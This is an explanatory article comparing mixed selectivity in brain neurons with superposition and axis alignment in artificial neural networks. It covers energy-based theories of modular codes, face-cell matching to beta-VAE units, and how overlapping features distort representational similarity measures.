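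Fusi and colleagues give another example with two cells, one for each ear, and the task of judging which side is louder. Only the difference between the cells' responses matters, but a readout trained on a few noisy sounds may also put some weight on their sum by accident. If an earlier stage passes on only the difference, the readout can't use the sum. Recognising an object from different angles has the same structure, because most of the variation in the image is irrelevant to what the object is. They conclude that the brain has to discard some dimensions as well as create others.

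### Mixing and noise

Whether mixed or pure cells cope better with noise depends on what the brain has to recover. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) found in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that mixed populations led to far fewer decoding errors than pure ones with the same number of spikes.

Suppose a population of cells fires ten spikes to represent one sound and one light. A pure code has a cell for each value of each variable, so the "loud" and "bright" cells fire five spikes each. If the sound becomes quiet, five of the ten spikes come from the "quiet" cell instead of the "loud" cell. In a combination code, the "loud and bright" cell fires all ten spikes, and a different cell fires all ten if either variable changes. If every cell has the same independent noise, the responses to the loud and quiet sounds are twice as far apart in the combination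 code, so they are harder to confuse.

The combination code uses fewer spikes but needs more cells. Three variables with ten values each take 1,000 cells, compared with 30 in the pure code. Its errors may also be worse. In the pure code, the situations that are easiest to confuse differ in only one variable, so most errors leave the other variables correct. The combination code makes all situations equally easy to confuse, so an error can get every variable wrong.

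In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, Orhan and Ma (2015) found a case in which mixing does harm. They assumed that when two objects appear together, a cell's average response is a combination of its responses to each object alone, as recordings suggest. They calculated how precisely a decoder could recover each object from the noisy responses. Some common forms of mixing severely reduced this precision, usually more than a large increase in noise would have. The loss was worse with more objects.

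Two cells are enough to show the effect. Let x and y be the strengths of two objects, and suppose the cells respond with

r₁ = 0.75x + 0.25y and r₂ = 0.25x + 0.75y.

A decoder can recover x as 1.5r₁ − 0.5r₂, but if each cell has independent noise, the estimate is about 1.6 times as noisy as a single cell's response. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 3.6 times as noisy. With equal weights, both cells respond to the objects in the same way, so no decoder can separate the objects.

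The harm comes from cells mixing the objects in similar ways. If one cell responds to the sum of x and y and the other to their difference, with suitable scaling, the decoder recovers x and y without amplifying the noise. This is the same harmless rotation as in the earlier example of French text and computer code. Orhan and Ma found that the harm was smaller when cells differed in how they mixed the objects, or when their noise was correlated in a particular way.

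Their result is compatible with the 2013 experiment. They asked how well a decoder can recover the original objects, whereas Rigotti and colleagues asked how many rules a readout can implement. Responses that depend on combinations help a readout implement more rules, even when blending makes the original objects harder to recover.

### Generalising without giving up flexibility

Cells that each respond to a single variable generalise well but limit what can be read out from them, while a full set of combination cells allows more to be read out but generalises poorly. A population can get most of both benefits by representing the separate variables strongly and their combinations weakly.

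Suppose a third cell, C, is added to cells A and B and fires with strength s when exactly one of them is active. A readout is trained to detect loud sounds in dim light, where the cells' activity is (0, 0, 0) without a loud sound and (1, 0, s) with one. The boundary farthest from both patterns gives a score of A + sC and a threshold of (1 + s²)/2. The same readout can then be tested in bright light.

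| Strength s | Threshold | Score for quiet, bright | Score for loud, bright | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1 | Both correct |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 | Both wrong |

The readout generalises whenever s is below 1, and the third cell lets a linear readout compute exclusive-or whenever s is above 0. But noise easily hides a weak signal. If each cell has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and s is 0.5, a readout of cell A is wrong about 2% of the time, while the best linear readout of exclusive-or is wrong about 16% of the time.

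Bernardi, Benna and colleagues found a compromise of this kind in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020). Monkeys learned, for each of four pictures, what to do and whether to expect a reward. The rules sometimes reversed without a signal, so the monkeys had to keep track of which set of rules, or context, applied. To test generalisation, the researchers trained decoders for variables such as context in some situations and tested them in others. The decoders succeeded for several variables in both brain regions, yet a linear readout could still learn many other ways of dividing the situations.

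A linear readout can generalise well without each cell standing for one variable. Rotating all the patterns of activity together changes what individual cells respond to but preserves how the patterns are arranged relative to one another, so a linear readout generalises just as well and can follow just as many rules. Good generalisation is therefore evidence about that arrangement, but only weak evidence about whether each cell stands for one variable.

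The two kinds of representation can also follow one another. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, prefrontal cells first represented numbers together with details such as their order. The population then represented the decision, "same" or "different", in a few dimensions that did not depend on the numbers. This decision code generalised to new pairs of numbers.

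### Do cells fall into types?

In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019), Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues challenged the idea that frontal cells mix variables at random. They recorded from cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, while rats did a task that combined judging smells with weighing rewards. A clustering method sorted the cells into distinct groups without being given a list of expected cell types. Each group's responses matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence. Cells that sent signals to the striatum, a deeper region involved in choosing actions, mainly represented the overall value of an option.

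Whether a confidence cell counts as pure depends on which variables the researcher lists. Suppose it fires at 0.9 after a correct choice on an easy smell, 0.6 after a correct choice on a hard one, 0.4 after a mistake on a hard one, and 0.1 after a mistake on an easy one. Difficulty lowers the response after correct choices and raises it after mistakes, so a researcher who listed only difficulty and correctness would call this a nonlinear mixed cell. A researcher who also listed confidence would call it pure.

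Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) point out in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* that researchers tend to call a cell pure if it responds to position, even though position has two coordinates, but mixed if it responds to position and context. They also warn that some apparently pure cells may be mixed cells that nobody has tested with enough variables. Adding variables to a test can only make more cells look mixed, and with enough trials even a variable's tiny influence on a cell becomes detectable. Counts of mixed cells therefore mean little without the size of each influence.

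Posani, Wang and colleagues made the largest comparison across regions so far in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (preprint 2024, *Nature* 2026). They analysed more than 14,000 units recorded from 43 cortical regions in mice doing the same decision task. Earlier studies were hard to compare because they often used different animals, regions and tasks.

Posani and colleagues asked whether the cells in each region fall into groups with similar response profiles. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, cells in primary sensory areas, such as the one for vision, were specialised, but cells elsewhere were much more varied. The response profiles still revealed which region a cell came from. Posani compares this to a map of voters, where districts have clear leanings but neighbours within them disagree.

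Brain scans can give a different impression, possibly because they measure the combined activity of many thousands of cells at each point. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* found separate populations specialised for at least one aspect of a task in every region of the human cortex. But a small patch of cortex could respond mainly to one variable while its individual cells respond to combinations.

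Cells that fall into groups also need not be pure, because every cell in a group could respond to the same combination of variables. Grouping limits dimensionality only if there are too few groups, because a second cell with the same profile adds no new axis. This may be why Posani and colleagues could find specialised groups in sensory areas and still report that a linear readout could learn over 90% of possible divisions in every region. That figure is more impressive when there are more situations, since pure cells alone reach 88% with two on/off variables but only 41% with three.

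Fusi co-wrote the 2013, 2016, 2020 and 2026 papers, so they are not independent confirmations. But other groups have also found mixed cells. Vaccari and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats judged the rate of flashes and clicks. Few cells in the rats' parietal cortex, near the top of the brain, tracked only the choice or only the sense involved. They also describe a paralysed patient whose parietal cells were partly mixed. Separate groups of cells represented the hand and the shoulder, but within each group, cells mixed the side of the body with whether the patient imagined or attempted the movement.

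### Which tasks favour which cells

Fusi and colleagues agree that specialised cells are best when a task depends on a single variable. These cells are also useful when one brain region needs only one variable from another, as in the rats' connection to the striatum. Mixed cells could send the same information, but the receiving cells would then have to combine many inputs to recover that variable and cancel out the others.

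Nonlinear mixing is most useful when the right response depends on an arbitrary combination of variables, or when the same cells have to serve many different readouts. The prefrontal cortex probably faces more of these demands than the parietal cortex. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports more nonlinear mixed cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task. But Vaccari and colleagues report that reward was mixed nonlinearly less than other variables in both regions. There is little benefit in combining a variable with others if it matters in the same way whatever else is happening.

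To apply a rule to new situations, an animal needs neural activity that mostly represents each variable separately. Brain regions that must both generalise and respond flexibly are therefore likely to contain representations like those Bernardi and colleagues found. Looking there for cells that respond only to single variables or only to combinations may be the wrong test.

### High dimensionality is not superposition

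Mixed selectivity and superposition can both produce cells that are hard to interpret, but superposition fits more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, while mixed selectivity uses more dimensions than there are variables. In the sound and light example, two variables occupy three dimensions because their combination has its own dimension. If the combination is counted as a feature, there are three features in three dimensions, and a readout can recover each exactly, even if the third cell fires at 3, 7, 5 and 2.

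The readout can follow 16 rules, each a different weighted sum of the same three cells' activity rather than a separate stored feature. Likewise, the monkeys' prefrontal cells supported about 17 million divisions with only 24 dimensions.

Features in superposition would overlap less if there were more cells. But the prefrontal recordings already contained about ten times as many cells as the task had situations, so a shortage of cells for this task cannot explain why the cells mixed its variables. The two codes also depend on different conditions, since superposition works well when few features are active together, whereas the monkeys had to keep both objects, their order and the current task in mind at once on every trial.

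## Whether brains and artificial networks face the same costs

A brain uses energy when its cells fire, while most artificial networks spend the same computation on a unit whether or not it is active. Each spike sends signals across many synapses, the junctions between cells. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) cites evidence that these signals account for most of the energy that spiking uses. A cell that stands for one rarely seen person therefore uses little energy, because it seldom fires. A brain can thus save energy by using selective cells, while an ordinary artificial layer can save computation by sharing units between concepts. Mixture-of-experts models are closer to brains in this respect, because they skip the computation for most of their units.

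### How saving energy can separate factors

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, showed that saving energy can favour selective cells even if they are active most of the time. Their argument relies on the fact that firing rates can't go below zero.

Suppose an animal has to represent two independent factors, such as its position on a track (f₁) and the brightness of a light (f₂), and each varies evenly between −1 and 1. A cell for position alone needs a baseline of 1 to keep its firing rate from going negative, so it fires at f₁ + 1, and a cell for brightness fires at f₂ + 1. The brain could instead use one cell for the sum, (f₁ + f₂)/√2, and one for the difference, (f₁ − f₂)/√2. This mixed code is the rotation from the example of French text and computer code, and it loses no information. But both factors can be at −1 together, which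 takes the sum to −1.41, and the difference can fall equally low, so each mixed cell needs a baseline of 1.41. If energy is the average of the squared firing rates, these higher baselines raise the total for the two cells from 2.67 to 4.67.

The proof assumes independent factors with the same range and a limit on the size of the readout weights. It also assumes at least as many cells as factors, so superposition does not arise.

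The theorem also assumes that firing rates are a linear function of the factors. The original version left this out, and in October 2026 Whittington and colleagues published a correction with a counterexample. In it, four cells respond to the positive and negative parts of the sum and difference of f₁ and f₂. None needs a baseline, and this mixed code uses half the energy of the best linear one. But selective cells use exactly the same energy as this mixed code if one fires when f₁ is above zero, another fires when it is below, and two more do the same for f₂. Energy then gives no reason to prefer either code. Real brains do split variables like this. In the retina, some cells respond to increases in light and others to decreases.

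Which split code uses less energy depends on how one measures energy. If energy is proportional to total firing instead of its square, the mixed code uses about 6% less for the two factors above. But if only one factor differs from zero at a time, the mixed code uses 41% more, because two cells have to fire instead of one. So when features are rare, sharing units is better if units are scarce, but dedicated cells are better if cells are plentiful and firing takes a lot of energy.

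### Combinations that never occur

Whittington and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to predict an animal's location and the positions of objects around it. With a ReLU and energy penalties, two types of unit formed. One type resembled grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places, and the other resembled cells that fire at a certain distance and direction from an object. Without the ReLU, all the units looked alike and mixed the two factors. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the grid-like units shifted their firing towards the objects.

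In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found that it matters most whether the factors' extreme values can occur together, and that the factors don't have to be independent. In the example above, suppose the sizes of the two factors never add up to more than 1, so neither can be extreme unless the other is near zero. The sum and difference cells then need a much lower baseline.

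| Possible combinations | Energy, selective cells | Energy, mixed cells |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| None with both factors extreme | 2.33 | 1.33 |

In one simulation by Dorrell and colleagues, removing a single data point at a corner of the range made mixed units optimal. This sensitivity comes partly from requiring perfect reconstruction. When the researchers allowed small errors, the networks ignored very rare combinations.

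The theory may explain why two experiments on grid cells disagreed. In one, rewards stayed in the same places all day, and the cells' firing shifted towards them. In the other, animals also spent time looking for randomly placed rewards, and the cells continued to represent only space. Position and reward were correlated in both experiments, but every combination of the two could occur only in the second. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the difference in networks, whose units represented position and reward separately until every room had fixed rewards.

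Ordinary artificial networks satisfy only some of these conditions. ReLU keeps activations from going negative, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, resembles a limit on the energy that synapses use. But in Dorrell and colleagues' theory, separation comes only from the penalty on activity, which ordinary training usually lacks. This is consistent with results from toy networks, where an L1 penalty on activations produced more monosemantic units.

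A penalty on activity may not be enough to give each unit a single preference unless activity is also kept from going below zero. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* compares several networks with cells in MSTd, a region of the monkey brain that responds to the motion an animal sees as it moves. These cells typically prefer a single direction of rotation. Networks with non-negative activity tended to have units that did the same, while units in a network with only an L1 penalty on activity often preferred several directions.

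### Noise and learning from single events

A brain cell's response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next, while a trained network normally gives the same activations every time. A cell's spike count usually varies more when its firing rate is higher, so the higher baselines of mixed cells also add noise. In the example where all combinations are possible, if noise variance is proportional to the average rate, reading position from the sum and difference cells gives 41% more noise variance than reading it from the position cell. If the noise is the same at every rate, the two codes are equally reliable.

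However, noise does not always favour cells that each represent a single variable, because combination cells can make fewer errors with the same number of spikes, as the previous section showed. Noise is a stronger argument against superposition, because interference uses up some of the margin for error that noise requires. Noise also makes it useful to have several similar cells, because their average is more reliable than any one of them. Dorrell and colleagues list noise among the influences that their theory still leaves out.

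Learning from a single event favours codes with little overlap, as in the explanation of concept cells. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in artificial networks, where an update that helps one computation can disturb others that use the same units. But training usually presents examples in mixed order, so later updates can repair the damage. A brain has no such opportunity when a person meets someone only once, so artificial networks have less need to keep concepts separate.

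However, fast learning need not favour cells that each represent a single variable. Whittington and colleagues mention cells in the rodent hippocampus that are highly selective for the combination of a particular item and a particular place. These cells may help animals form new memories quickly.

### Matching face cells to model units

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, tested whether single cells in a monkey's brain match single units of a network trained to separate factors. They used recordings of 159 cells in a face-selective region of the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, while monkeys looked at 2,100 faces.

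The network was a β-VAE, which compresses each image into a few units and reconstructs the image from them, with a penalty that keeps the units independent. One trained network used 11 units, for properties such as age, hairstyle and smiling. When 300 people chose a label for each unit from 17 options, an average of 32% chose the most popular one, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71%, so some units had no obvious name.

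Higgins and colleagues compared the network with the brain by predicting each cell's response from all the model's units, using a method that favours few nonzero weights. The alignment score is high if one unit has nearly all the weight and low if the weight is spread evenly. The score does not measure how much of the cell's response the units explain.

The β-VAE scored higher than every alternative, including a face-recognition network, ordinary autoencoders, standard statistical methods for finding components, and a largely handmade model that had previously given the best account of these cells. It also beat random units with equally sparse weights. It scored about as high as small groups of the monkeys' own cells did when compared with the whole population. Those groups scored below the maximum of 1 because many cells had similar preferences.

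The most relevant control replaced the recorded responses with linear mixtures of them, which lowered the β-VAE's score nearly to that of random units. The match therefore depended on the responses of individual cells, not just on the information in the population. In a 2020 preprint, *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*, the same team also reconstructed recognisable versions of new faces from as few as twelve cells.

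### Are there better directions than single cells?

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) analysed the same face-cell recordings and found directions that were easier to interpret than single cells. They grouped images that produced similar patterns of activity and used the centre of each group as a direction. They measured how closely the images that most strongly activated each direction resembled one another. They also simulated a test in which a person sees images that activate a cell and has to pick another image that does the same.

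The directions did better than single units in an image classifier, in two sets of recordings from monkeys, and in human brain scans. In the face-cell data, they also scored higher than single cells on the alignment measure that Higgins and colleagues had used.

The two results are compatible. Higgins and colleagues showed that single cells match the model better than arbitrary mixtures do, while Klindt and colleagues showed that carefully chosen mixtures can match it even better.

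Klindt and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that brains may use superposition, but there are other explanations. In the image classifier, they compared 256 units with 256 directions, and the result does not require more features than dimensions. The units might only be at an angle to the features. The directions also have an advantage because the method finds them using groups of images with similar activity, while the units were not selected this way. The directions were more interpretable than the units even in untrained networks, so some of the difference doesn't come from features learned in training.

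### Axes that different systems share

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that the axes of neural populations were consistent between individuals, between different artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images or sound. If the axes were arbitrary, two brains or networks could represent the same information without any of their individual units matching. The paper also reports that these axes need fewer active cells and less wiring to later cells, and help with generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

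de Varda and colleagues applied the same kind of test to 12 language models. They matched each unit in one system to the most similar unit in another and measured the correlation on new sentences. They then rotated one system's axes at random and repeated the matching. Rotation preserves all the distances between activity patterns, so any drop in the score shows that the original axes matter.

The average correlation between models fell from 0.27 to 0.25. The average correlation between model units and small regions of human brain scans fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one of de Varda and colleagues' experiments and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. These differences are small, but every model showed them. The best possible rotation produced better matches than the original axes in every model, and much better matches with other models and with linguistic features. According to de Varda and colleagues,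 the original axes are much closer to the best ones in sensory brain regions and vision networks, perhaps because language models have to use the same units for more purposes.

The effect appeared in the residual stream, where one might expect the axes to be arbitrary because no nonlinearity is applied to each coordinate. It was close to zero before training and grew as the models learned. It may come from the optimiser, which adjusts each weight separately, or from the neurons that write to the stream.

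Similar goals and constraints could explain why different systems develop similar axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes these similar axes to the demands of the task. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington prove that if firing rates can't be negative and cells' responses differ enough, all the most efficient codes of a certain kind contain the same cell responses. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that networks develop units for categories such as faces without any information that faces matter to people, so biological importance is not necessary for such units to form.

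An axis that two networks share need not stand for a single concept. For example, each network might develop a unit that responds to both cats and cars. Evidence that single units matter is therefore not enough to show that each unit stands for one concept.

### The same features can look different

Researchers often compare whole populations instead, with methods that ignore rotations. These methods can't show whether each concept has its own unit, and superposition can also make them misleading. Liu, Issa and colleagues showed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) that two systems with identical features can look dissimilar because different features overlap in each.

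Two systems can each represent the same three independent features with two units. In system A, features 1 and 3 share a unit, with opposite signs, and feature 2 has its own. In system B, features 2 and 3 share a unit in the same way, and feature 1 has its own. If the features are rarely active together, a suitable readout can usually recover all three from either system. To compute a standard measure of similarity, we make a 3 × 3 table for each system of the overlaps between its features, including each feature with itself. We then multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the sum of squared entries in one table, which is the same for both systems here. The result is 3/5, although the two systems represent the same features.

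| Pair of systems | Features in common | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Three features in two units, with different overlaps | 3 of 3 | 0.60 |
| Three features in three units, with no overlaps | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

The pair that shares fewer features gets the higher score. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in larger simulations. If two systems each compress 1,000 features into 100 units at random, their formula gives a similarity of only about 0.09.

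The researchers recovered the features with sparse autoencoders and compared those instead. This restored most of the similarity in artificial data. In pairs of image models, one model's latents usually predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. Some of that gain may come from the method, because the researchers trained the autoencoders to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's latents.

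A brain and a network can therefore represent the same things and still have a low similarity score. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that the score can also be high when two systems share only some features.

### What recordings have not tested

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions only on artificial data and artificial networks. They leave open whether sparse features in superposition describe brain activity well, and whether sparse autoencoders can recover those features from recordings. They also acknowledge that the same kinds of selective cells occur in different individuals and even species. If brains assign important features to cells in similar ways, assuming random compression overstates how different those brains should look.

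Superposition is especially hard to establish in a brain when researchers record only a small sample of its cells. A recording of 159 cells may contain traces of far more than 159 features, but the millions of unrecorded cells could provide enough dimensions for each feature to have its own. In an artificial network, researchers can at least record every unit in a layer.

A cell can look more selective than it is when researchers test too few stimuli, and less selective when they leave a variable out of the analysis. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal tracking three objects whose positions are correlated. Each unit represented one object. When they left one object out of the analysis, the units for that object appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two.

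The energy theory also needs a more direct test. Its best evidence from brains comes from two grid-cell experiments that predate the theory and differed in more than which combinations of position and reward were possible. An experiment could instead follow the same cells while changing only those combinations. If the theory is right, cells that represent only position should also begin to respond to reward when some of the extreme combinations stop occurring.
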